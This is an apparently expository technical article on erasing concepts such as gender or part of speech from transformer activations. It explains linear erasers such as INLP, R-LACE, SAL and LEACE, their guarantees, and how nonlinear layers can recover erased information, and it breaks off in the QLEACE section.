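# Linear and kernel concept erasure in transformer layers, and the recovery of erased information

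## What it means to erase a concept from a transformer's activations

Concept erasure techniques edit a neural network's internal vectors, called activations, to remove information about a chosen attribute of the input, called a concept. A concept might be the gender of the person a text describes or the part of speech of a word. Researchers use labeled examples to fit an eraser, a function that takes an activation and returns an altered one. They try to preserve all other information in the activation. The network's weights do not change.

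The best-understood erasers are linear. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that after its edit, no linear predictor of the concept can beat a constant guess. But an activation edited halfway through a transformer still passes through the remaining layers, which are nonlinear and may be able to recover the concept.

### How a vector travels through a transformer

The transformer is, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put it, the standard architecture for large language models. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector per token, usually several hundred to several thousand numbers long. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to each vector. Leaving normalization and a few other details aside, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024)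 gives the update for token *i* at layer *l* as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where *h* is the token's vector, *a* is the contribution of attention and *f* that of the feed-forward part.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens in view, multiplies their vectors by learned matrices, and adds the weighted sum to the token's own vector. In a left-to-right language model, the tokens in view are the current one and those before it. Researchers have tested many erasers on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words using the tokens on both sides. In either kind of model, the vector at "graduated" in "She graduated from Lehigh University" can pick up gender from the vector at "She".

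The feed-forward part handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function (the simplest one turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinear function lets the output depend on combinations of entries, such as whether two of them are large at once. Without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to one, and the part could compute only weighted sums of the vector's entries. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, the feed-forward parts hold about two thirds of a model's parameters.

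These running vectors are also the only channel through which the parts of a transformer communicate across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. Editing every token's vector after layer 6 therefore affects everything that later layers compute. Editing only one token's vector erases an attribute much less effectively, because attention in the next layer can retrieve the same attribute from neighbouring tokens.

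### Labels, probes and chance

Much of the erasure literature uses *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 397,340 short online biographies in 28 occupations. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns, and they acknowledge that the binary label is a simplification. Their hypothetical example is Nancy Lee, a registered nurse who "graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998". A classifier must predict the occupation from the biography without its first sentence. For erasure, the activation X is a vector that a language model computes for the biography, and the concept Z is the gender label. The eraser should remove Z while preserving information about the occupation.

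To find out whether X reveals Z, researchers train a probe, a classifier that takes activations as input and predicts the label. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and predicts "woman" if the sum exceeds a threshold. A nonlinear probe can be a small neural network or a kernel machine, which applies linear methods to nonlinear features of the vector. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) uses a two-layer neural probe with 128 hidden units.

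A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with chance accuracy, also known as the majority baseline, which is the score from always guessing the most common label. If 55 of every 100 biographies describe men, a classifier that ignores the vector and always answers "man" gets 55%. Chance accuracy varies widely between concepts. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained linear probes on BERT for several properties of words. The probe for named-entity labels (whether a word is part of the name of a person, place or organisation) reached 93.5%, and the probe for coarse part of speech reached 92.3%. Chance accuracy was 86.1% for named entities and 31.8% for part of speech, so using the activations added about 7 points and 61 points respectively. For this reason, Avitan and colleagues report leakage, the accuracy of a probe on erased activations minus chance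 accuracy, in percentage points.

The probe also has to be trained from scratch on the erased activations and tested on examples held back from training. An eraser can shift the vectors enough to make an old probe fail, even though a retrained one can still detect the concept.

A probe's score can overstate or understate what an activation encodes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which Hewitt and Liang assigned random labels to words and found that probes, especially nonlinear ones, could learn them by memorizing each word's label. A high score may therefore reflect the probe's capacity more than the activation's content. This concern applies mostly to word-level concepts such as part of speech, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to run the same check on properties of whole sentences. A score at chance shows only that this probe, with this training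 data, found nothing. Avitan and colleagues accordingly describe their own results as measurements under a fixed protocol, not as guarantees.

### Why anyone would want to erase a concept

One motive is fairness. A company that sorts job candidates by their biographies may not want gender to influence the result, but deleting the words that reveal gender does not fully prevent this. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and words such as "she", "his" and "mrs", then compared how often the classifier correctly identified women and men in the same occupation, such as surgeons. The difference between those two rates, the true-positive-rate gap, shrank but did not vanish, and it still tracked the existing gender imbalance of each occupation. The rest of a biography contains many other hints about gender, and they all end up in the model's vector for the text, so the idea is to edit that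 vector instead.

Belrose and colleagues tested this on BERT. Linear erasure of gender reduced the accuracy of occupation prediction only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the occupation classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement. The classifier was a logistic regression, so this reversal did not require nonlinearity. The gap probably grew because the guarantee covers gender only across the whole collection, so the vectors of women and men within a single occupation can still differ.

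The other motive is to find out whether a model uses an attribute, by removing the attribute and measuring how the output changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method, which they call amnesic probing, because ordinary probing cannot answer that question. For example, a linear probe detected the beginnings of phrases in BERT's final activations with 85.1% accuracy, against a chance level of 59.3%, but erasing this information changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing coarse part of speech cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%. (In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, accuracy started near 57%, and erasing phrase beginnings lowered it by less than a point, while erasing part of speech lowered it by more than 20.) Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much erasure harmed word prediction.

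Belinkov describes a related result in which models encode some properties incidentally, even when those properties never vary in the training data and so are useless for the task. A concept can therefore be readable from a model's activations without the model using it.

### Same-layer recovery, later-layer recovery and behavioural effect

Claims that an eraser "worked" or "failed" tend to run together three questions about what happens after the edit.

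1. Can a nonlinear probe predict the concept from the erased activation itself? This is same-layer recovery.
2. If the network runs on from the erased activation, can a probe predict the concept from a later layer? This is later-layer recovery.
3. Does the model's output change? This is the behavioural effect.

Same-layer recovery, later-layer recovery and behavioural effects need not occur together, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a twelve-layer, left-to-right model reads biographies, half of them about women, and predicts the occupation from the last token's vector. An engineer uses a linear eraser to remove gender from every token's vector after layer 6. On the last token, a new linear probe for gender now scores 50%, which is chance, but a small neural network scores 80%, so gender has survived in a nonlinear form. At layer 9, a linear probe scores only 52%. Layers 7 to 9 could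 in principle have computed what the small neural network computed, but training fixed their weights before the erasure, and those weights happen not to combine the right entries. The model predicts the same occupations as before.

Suppose the engineer now applies a much more thorough nonlinear eraser, but only to the last token. The small neural network's accuracy also falls to 50%. But the vector at "She", near the start of the biography, is intact. Attention in layer 7 copies from it, and a linear probe at layer 9 scores 90%, so gender is recoverable at a later layer even though recovery failed at the layer where it was erased. The eraser may also affect occupation. If most nurses in the collection are women, an eraser strong enough to hide gender will probably obscure some of what distinguishes nurses from surgeons, and the output will change even if it never depended on gender.

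Erased information could plausibly return through an unedited token. In experiments on BERT's intermediate layers, Elazar and colleagues did not apply the eraser to the special marker tokens that BERT adds to each text, because they had not fitted it on those tokens.

Belrose and colleagues point to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which a model's output cannot carry more information about a concept than its hidden states do. The same limit applies to later layers, so if the erased vectors of all tokens, taken jointly, were statistically independent of gender, no later layer could recover it and no probe could find it. If a later layer does recover gender, some information about it must have survived at the edited layer, in a nonlinear form or at some other token. A nonlinear probe that succeeds at layer 6 shows that later layers could extract gender, but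 it doesn't establish that these particular layers extract it.

Whether same-layer or later-layer recovery matters more depends on the purpose of the erasure. If an organisation gives erased vectors to outsiders, who can train any classifier they like, only same-layer recovery matters. For a scientist who wants to know whether a model uses part of speech, later-layer recovery is the main problem, because an unchanged output might mean either that the model never used the concept or that the next few layers restored it.

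### What evidence answers which question

Same-layer recovery takes the least computation to study, because researchers can run the model once, store the activations, erase the concept and train probes on the result. Proofs also help, since a proof can cover every predictor in a class, while an experiment tests one probe at a time. Nonlinear erasers are harder to study because few such proofs exist for them. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) complain that researchers using existing methods cannot tell whether an attribute is gone or merely harder to recover.

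Stored activations do not show what later layers would do with the edited vector. Testing that requires putting the vector back into the model, running the remaining layers and training new probes on each of them, while recording which tokens and layers were edited. Some nonlinear erasers cannot be tested this way without modification. Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator, a strong kernel-based method, may return a vector with a different number of entries from the original, which the next layer cannot accept. Probe results for such an eraser therefore measure only whether the concept can be recovered at the same layer.

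Testing whether a concept affects a model's behaviour requires erasing it while the model runs and measuring the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise distinguishes plain probes, which identify what is decodable, from the interventions that causal claims need. Such claims also need a control, because almost any edit does some harm. Elazar and colleagues compared each erasure with the removal of equally many random directions. For coarse part of speech, word prediction accuracy was 61.9% after targeted erasure and 89.7% after random removal, so the concept itself seems to matter. For grammatical dependency labels, their eraser had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.3%, and a difference that small is weak evidence that BERT relies on dependency labels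 in particular.

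## Linear erasers and what they guarantee

Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to hide dependency labels, partly because they used an eraser called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a concept with two values, such as gender in the biographies, deleting one well-chosen direction is enough. The main linear erasers differ mostly in how they choose the direction to delete and what they put in its place.

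A linear eraser multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix P and may add a constant vector. If P were invertible, a probe could undo the edit, so P has to map at least one direction to zero, giving the same output for any two activations that differ only along that direction. A projection is a map that changes nothing further when applied a second time, and the erasers below are projections or close to it. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point in the remaining space, while an oblique projection moves points into that space at an angle, so they generally don't land on the nearest point.

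A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose an activation has two entries, x1 and x2. The concept Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, x2 follows a standard normal distribution independent of Z, and x1 = x2 + Z. On its own, x2 carries no information about Z, but a probe given both entries can recover Z exactly by computing x1 − x2.

### INLP: delete what the classifier used, then repeat

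Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP. It has three steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. For a two-valued concept, its weights form a single vector w.
2. Multiply every activation by I − ww^⊤/(w^⊤w), which sets the component along w to zero and makes this classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat until no classifier beats chance.

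*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes each projection as removing exactly the direction the current classifier uses, and the repetition as a search for predictive directions that remain. For a two-valued concept, each round removes one dimension.

In the example, the first classifier has weights (1, −1). Deleting that direction leaves (x1 + x2)/2 in both entries, which equals x2 + Z/2. A second classifier can still predict Z from the sign of this number with about 69% accuracy. INLP therefore runs a second round, deletes the direction (1, 1), and returns (0, 0) for every input. This erases Z but also destroys x2, which was never informative about Z.

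Real activations have more dimensions, so erasure does less damage. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, and the accuracy of a linear gender classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%. For BERT's vectors of biographies, they used 300 classifiers. Occupation accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the gap in true-positive rate between women and men fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

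INLP improved on earlier methods, which deleted hand-picked directions such as the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man". After ten such deletions, a linear classifier still identified the gender association of GloVe words with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, but later work overturned that conclusion.

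### R-LACE and spectral removal: one direction is enough

INLP optimizes the classifier and then reacts to it. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, optimized the two together, as a game. A classifier with weights θ tries to minimize its prediction loss ℓ, while an orthogonal projection P, which may delete only k dimensions, tries to maximize it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_{n}\ell\left(z_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\right)$$

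For least-squares regression, the game's exact solution is to delete the direction given by the covariance between the activations and the concept. INLP's first regression instead finds that covariance multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix of the activations, which is generally a different direction. The paper proves that INLP can therefore delete more dimensions than necessary.

There was no such formula for classification. The set of orthogonal projections is also hard to search, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The method, R-LACE, therefore searches the larger set of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum, which includes these averages. It alternates gradient steps for the classifier and for P, and moves P back into the set after each step.

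Ravfogel and colleagues tested both methods on BERT's vectors of biographies, which they had first compressed to 300 dimensions.

| Eraser | Dimensions deleted | Gender accuracy (chance 53.5%) | Occupation accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
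| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Removing one direction with R-LACE hid gender from a linear probe about as well as removing 100 directions with INLP. It lowered occupation accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 7.2 for INLP. INLP found many gender directions mostly because of how it searches.

The same paper applied R-LACE to the raw pixels of face photographs. Deleting one direction for "glasses" reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to within a percentage point of chance by adding something like sunglasses to every face. Erasure makes the groups alike on average, which doesn't require removing the concept from each example.

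Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, arrived at nearly the same direction without training any classifier. Their method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), computes the cross-covariance matrix, which has one row per entry of the activation and one column per entry of the label, and records how strongly each pair varies together. A singular value decomposition then sorts the directions in activation space by their covariance with the concept. SAL deletes the first k of them and keeps the rest. (A kernel version does the same with nonlinear features.)

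Fitting SAL on BERT representations of the biographies took 0.35 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for INLP. Deleting two directions with SAL reduced occupation accuracy from 80% to 78% and the gap from 0.21 to 0.09. INLP reduced the gap further, to 0.06, but lowered occupation accuracy to 69%.

Deleting one direction with SAL did not change gender accuracy on GloVe, while deleting two lowered it to 50.2%. This is odd because one direction should suffice for a two-valued concept. A likely explanation is that the vectors were not centred before the decomposition, so the first direction mostly captured the average of all word vectors and only the second captured the difference between the genders.

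Linear erasure needs only the difference between the two class means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed Mean Projection, which subtracts one class's mean activation from the other's and deletes the resulting direction. On word vectors, one such projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP scored better on one test of stereotyped associations.

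### The LEACE theorem

Why the difference between class means should matter so much became clear with *LEACE*. Write Z as a vector with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Belrose and colleagues say that X linearly guards Z if no predictor of the form b + WX achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss function. Convex losses include squared error and the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. The theorem is that three conditions are equivalent:

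- X linearly guards Z.
- Every class has the same mean activation, E[X | Z = j] = E[X].
- Every entry of X has zero covariance with every entry of Z, Cov(X, Z) = 0.

The proof is short. Suppose first that the class means are equal, and take any linear predictor. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean, and that is now the same for every class. So

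$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b+WX,\,Z)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[X],\,Z)\big]$$

and the right-hand side is the loss of a constant prediction. The linear predictor has gained nothing.

For the converse, suppose no linear predictor has lower cross-entropy loss than the best constant predictor, which assigns each class j its overall frequency p_j. Then no change to the weights can lower the loss, so the gradient with respect to the weights is zero at the constant predictor. For class j, that gradient is p_j(E[X] − E[X | Z = j]), so the class mean equals the overall mean.

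The covariance condition follows from the identity Cov(X, Z_j) = p_j(E[X | Z = j] − E[X]), whose two sides vanish together.

This gives a simple test for an eraser. Let Σ_XZ be the cross-covariance matrix. Multiplying the activations by P also multiplies Σ_XZ by P, so the edit succeeds exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0, meaning that P maps every column of Σ_XZ to zero. With k classes, those columns span at most k − 1 dimensions. Erasing gender requires deleting one dimension, and erasing the 18 coarse part-of-speech tags requires deleting 17. By comparison, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions of BERT's activations and still left the tags detectable above chance. Mean Projection passes the test, and so does SAL if it deletes all the directions with nonzero covariance, though neither method was originally published with a proof of this.

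### The LEACE formula

Many matrices satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0, including the one that sets everything to zero. Belrose and colleagues looked for the one that minimizes the mean squared distance between the original and the edited activation. The answer is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}\,W\,\big(x-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

which is easiest to read from right to left.

- x − E[X] centres the activation, so that the edit leaves the overall mean where it was.
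- W is now the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix Σ_XX. After multiplication by W, all directions have variance 1 and no two orthogonal directions are correlated.
- P_{WΣ_XZ} is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept. It keeps the part that has to go.
- W⁺ undoes the whitening. The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which also works when some directions have no variance at all.
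- The subtraction takes the result out of x.

LEACE whitens activations because their entries are usually correlated. An orthogonal projection in the original coordinates discards a component that could partly be predicted from the remaining entries. In whitened coordinates, the discarded component is uncorrelated with everything that remains, so LEACE discards only what could not be linearly predicted from the rest. In the original coordinates, the result is an oblique projection. It is optimal for every weighting of the coordinates that comes from an inner product, so the user does not have to decide which directions matter most.

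For a two-valued concept, Σ_XZ reduces to a single vector σ, the covariance of the activation with a numerical label, and if Σ_XX is invertible the formula becomes

$$r(x)=x-\sigma\;\frac{\sigma^\top\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])}{\sigma^\top\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\,\sigma}$$

The fraction is a score with weights Σ_XX⁻¹σ, the direction that INLP's first round would find if its classifier were a least-squares regression. The vector σ in front of it is the direction that SAL deletes. LEACE uses Σ_XX⁻¹σ to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, then moves the activation along σ. INLP uses its classifier's direction for both steps, and SAL uses σ for both.

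In the example, the variances of x1 and x2 are 2 and 1 and their covariance is 1, while Z covaries only with x1:

$$\Sigma_{XX}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights Σ_XX⁻¹σ are (1, −1), the denominator is 1, and the score is x1 − x2 = Z. LEACE subtracts Z from the first entry and returns (x2, x2). The squared change is Z², which is always 1. SAL and Mean Projection delete the first axis and return (0, x2), so their mean squared change is E[x1²] = 2.

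| Eraser | Output | Mean squared change | Accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | (x2 + Z, x2) | 0 | 100% |
| INLP, one round | (x2 + Z/2, x2 + Z/2) | 0.5 | 69% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 50% |
| SAL or Mean Projection | (0, x2) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (x2, x2) | 1 | 50% |

LEACE does better than SAL here because x2 is the best guess at x1 for someone who doesn't know Z, and LEACE fills the first entry with that guess instead of a zero. (The example is kind in another way. Since x2 is independent of Z, even a nonlinear probe would find nothing afterwards, which real activations do not promise.)

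How much this advantage matters depends on what processes the output. The outputs (0, x2) and (x2, x2) contain the same information. The same is true of the outputs of any two projections that delete the same directions, because applying one projection to the other's output gives the same result as applying it to the original input. A newly trained probe with unconstrained weights would therefore do equally well on either. But a transformer's later layers have fixed weights that were trained with the original x1 in the first position, so for them x2 is a better substitute than 0.

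On BERT's activations for biographies, LEACE reduced accuracy for gender to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster because it needs no gradient-based training. If the label of every activation is known at the time of editing, a variant called Oracle LEACE can do better. It subtracts each class's mean and adds back the overall mean. In the example, Oracle LEACE coincides with ordinary LEACE, whose score recovers Z perfectly.

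Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique one can also lengthen vectors. When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE at every layer of a model, the activations in some models grew without limit. To prevent this, they blend the LEACE matrix with SAL's just enough to keep the total variance from rising. Both matrices map Σ_XZ to zero, so any weighted average of them does too.

### Accuracy and new data

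The guarantee covers convex losses, which do not include accuracy. Suppose the erased activations of women's biographies form two equal clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those of men's biographies form two more of the same size at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so gender is linearly guarded. Yet a straight line can separate the cluster at (1, 1) from the other three, and predicting "woman" on that side and "man" on the other is right 75% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this line, because its loss is convex and its best fit is therefore a constant. The theorem thus protects against linear probes trained in the usual way, but a linear threshold can still predict gender better than chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks one class above the other.

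The theorem also assumes that the means and covariances are known, but in practice they are estimated from a sample. He and colleagues note that guardedness then holds on the data used to fit the eraser but not automatically on new data. A linear probe trained on the same examples used to fit LEACE performs at chance by construction, so its failure is not evidence about other data. On new examples the class means will differ slightly. The error in each estimated mean shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled examples, but an activation has hundreds or thousands of entries, and small errors across them can add up. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, leave precise finite-sample bounds to future work.

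Some evidence suggests that covariance-based erasers need fairly little data. Shao and colleagues fitted SAL on 5,000 tweets labelled with the writer's dialect group, 5% of the sentiment classifier's training set. The gap in true-positive rates between the groups was within 0.01 of the gap SAL left with all the labels in each of four versions of the dataset, and sentiment accuracy fell by at most a point. INLP with the same 5,000 labels cut sentiment accuracy from 72–76% to 57–59%, not far above chance. But these results measure fairness gaps, and a small gap does not establish that a new probe would fail to find the dialect. More data also does not help if the new activations come from a different population, since all of these methods assume that fitting data and later data have the same distribution.

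### Stacking a classifier on erased activations

People often erase a concept from a model's representations and then train a classifier for another task on them. *Null It Out* and *Amnesic Probing* both assumed that if this classifier is linear, its predictions cannot depend on the erased concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell found that this holds in one case but not in general.

Leakage can be measured as the reduction in cross-entropy that the best predictor in a given family achieves by using the activations. The concept is guarded if this reduction is smaller than a chosen ε. If no thresholded linear rule can predict a two-valued concept such as gender from the activations, the predictions of a linear classifier for a two-valued task cannot leak it either. The classifier applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the activations, so guessing gender from its yes-or-no answer in effect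 applies a threshold to the same sum.

The premise requires protection against thresholded rules, which equal class means do not provide. In the four-cluster example, a sentiment classifier whose boundary separated the cluster at (1, 1) from the other three would output "positive" only for women. The two-valued result therefore does not automatically apply to activations that LEACE has erased.

With more than two task classes, the assumption fails. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell construct a four-class softmax classifier (the standard multi-class version of logistic regression) with one weight vector for each quadrant, (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), all multiplied by a large number. The classifier puts nearly all its probability on the quadrant where the activation lies. In the four-cluster example, the quadrant determines the gender, so the predicted class reveals it. A linear probe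 can't recover any gender information from the scores before the softmax, because they are linear in the activation, but picking the largest score reveals the gender. Ravfogel et al. prove a general version for any data in which a set of hyperplanes cuts the space into regions with one concept value each.

The proof shows that a classifier can leak the erased concept, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one that does. Still, an occupation classifier for the biographies has 28 classes and a language model's output layer has tens of thousands, which is more than enough for such a leak to be possible.

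### Concepts that correlate with other things

INLP deletes whatever features its classifiers use, including features other than the concept's own. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that a trained probe put weight on other features even in a setup made as favourable as possible to learning only the concept's own. In the two-entry example, x2 contains nothing about Z, but the probe gives it a weight of −1 because subtracting it cancels the noise in x1. INLP then deletes x2 along with the concept. Kumar and colleagues also prove that this kind of unintended deletion can occur, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues observed that most of INLP's effects on word vectors came after linear classifiers had already failed to detect the concept.

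LEACE trains no probe, so it avoids this mistake, but correlations in the data still affect it. If most nurses in the data are women, erasing gender also removes some of the difference between nurses and surgeons.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* introduced SPLINCE to limit this loss. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a second condition to LEACE's. With Y as the label of a task that matters, such as occupation, the projection has to satisfy

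$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY}$$

so that it deletes the covariance with the concept and leaves the covariance with the task exactly as it was. Among the projections that do both, SPLINCE is the one that changes the activations least. No such projection exists if the concept and the task covary with the activation along the same direction, because P would have to delete and preserve it at once.

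The extra condition can require a larger change to the representation. Suppose the task in the two-entry example is to predict the original value of x1. That value's covariances with the two entries are 2 and 1 before erasure, and 1 and 1 after LEACE. SPLINCE restores the first covariance to 2 by returning (2x2, x2), which doubles LEACE's first entry to make up for the missing Z. The mean squared change rises from 1 to 2. The doubling doesn't help a retrained linear predictor, since 2x2 contains no more information than x2, but it might help one with fixed or constrained weights.

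In experiments where the task and the concept were strongly correlated, SPLINCE tended to preserve accuracy better than earlier erasers, both on the biographies and on multilingual toxic-text detection. The improvement extended to the worst-served group. It is not yet known whether keeping the covariance guarantees anything about the task's loss, or how to reduce the larger distortion in earlier layers.

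There is a limit that no choice of projection can get around. He and colleagues prove that if a two-valued task and a two-valued concept are associated, an eraser cannot hide the concept from linear predictors both in the whole population and within each task class, unless it gives up the linear task signal. The reason takes only a few lines. Suppose women and men in the same occupation have the same mean activation, m₁ for nurses and m₀ for surgeons. Let a be the share of women who are nurses and b the share of men who are. Then

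$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\text{woman}]-\mathbb{E}[X\mid\text{man}]=(a-b)\,(m_1-m_0)$$

This has to be zero for gender to be guarded overall. If a and b differ, m₁ must equal m₀, so a linear classifier can no longer tell nurses from surgeons.

SPLINCE keeps the linear task signal and guards the concept overall, so whenever the two are associated, it must leave the concept detectable within task classes. The same is true of LEACE unless it also erases the task signal. He et al. tested LEACE on four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, and attributes remained detectable within task classes in all four models. In chest X-rays, chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack on the erased activations as a whole did worse at finding them than guessing from the diagnosis.

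*Null It Out* had already addressed the problem in its fairness experiments by training each INLP classifier on people from a single randomly chosen occupation. He and colleagues' own eraser, TC-LEACE, removes the mean differences within each task class in closed form. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier loses under LEACE, with about as much leakage within diagnoses as LEACE had. But the concept stays predictable across the population to the extent that the task predicts it. Someone who can infer the diagnosis from the activation can still guess that a patient with a collapsed lung is more likely to have a chest tube.

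## Why a nonlinear layer can read what linear erasure leaves

A linear eraser gives every class the same average activation. If the erased concept is gender, any weighted sum of the activation's entries then has the same average for women and men, but its values can still spread more widely in one group. The nonlinear feed-forward part of the next layer can exploit this difference in spread, which linear predictors trained in the usual way can't do.

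### Equal means, unequal spread

Suppose an activation is a single number x, and two classes are equally common. In both classes, x is normally distributed with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in class A and 3 in class B. Because the means are equal, no linear predictor of the class has a lower convex loss than a constant guess, so LEACE returns x unchanged.

Values far from zero nevertheless come mostly from class B. The two bell curves cross where

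$$e^{-x^2/2}=\tfrac13\,e^{-x^2/18},\qquad\text{that is, at}\quad |x|=\tfrac32\sqrt{\ln 3}\approx 1.57$$

A predictor that answers "B" whenever |x| exceeds 1.57 is right for 88% of class A and 60% of class B, or 74% overall. No predictor can do better, because this one always picks the class that is more likely at the given x. (A single cut, answering "B" only when x itself exceeds 1.57, is right 62% of the time, which the guarantee permits because it doesn't cover accuracy.)

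A feed-forward layer needs only two hidden units to compute |x|. Write ReLU for the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Then

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

One unit has input weight 1 and the other −1. The sum of their outputs averages 0.80 in class A and 2.39 in class B, so the class means are no longer equal. A linear probe that adds the two outputs and compares the total with 1.57 reaches the full 74%. BERT uses GELU, a smoother function, but GELU(x) + GELU(−x) also grows steadily with |x|, so the same method works.

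Applying LEACE again after this layer doesn't remove the concept. The class difference now lies along the sum of the two units, so LEACE replaces that sum with its average and keeps the difference between the units. That difference is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, so the next layer can compute |x| again. With an eraser after every layer, the concept would still travel through the whole network, but a linear probe placed just after any eraser would not detect it.

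A layer can even expose the concept by accident. If the activations in each class are normal and centred on zero, a unit that computes ReLU(w·x) has average output s/√(2π), where s is the standard deviation of the class along the weight vector w. The class means therefore differ for any unit whose weights point along a direction of unequal spread. The difference can be tiny, though. Suppose the classes differ as above in one of 768 directions and have standard deviation 1 in all the others. For a unit with random weights, the two class averages typically differ by about 0.002, while the unit's output varies by about 0.58 from one input to the next. For a unit aligned with the direction in which the classes differ, the averages differ by 0.8. How much a later layer recovers therefore depends on its weights, which cannot be derived from the theory.

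Linear erasure leaves information in real activations that a small nonlinear function can recover. In their work on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT's final vectors for biographies. They then trained a softmax classifier on the erased vectors, choosing its weights so that a second classifier could infer gender from the label it predicted. With only four to eight labels, almost all the gender information could be recovered from the predicted label. When they instead trained classifiers to tell two occupations apart, the predictions leaked far less.

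### Matching covariances as well as means

Unequal spread is a difference in covariance, so one remedy is to equalize the covariances too. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extended the LEACE theorem from linear predictors to polynomials. A polynomial of degree N is a weighted sum of products of up to N entries. If every such product has the same average in every class, then by the same argument from Jensen's inequality, no polynomial of degree N has a lower convex loss than a constant. The converse holds for cross-entropy. The case N = 1 is the LEACE theorem, and N = 2 requires every class to have the same mean and covariance matrix.

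Their eraser, quadratic LEACE or QLEACE, meets the N = 2 condition with the smallest possible mean squared change. It applies a different map to each class i:

$$T_i(x)=A_i\,(x-m_i)+\bar m,\qquad A_i=\Sigma_i^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_i^{1/2}\,\bar\Sigma\,\Sigma_i^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_i^{-1/2}$$

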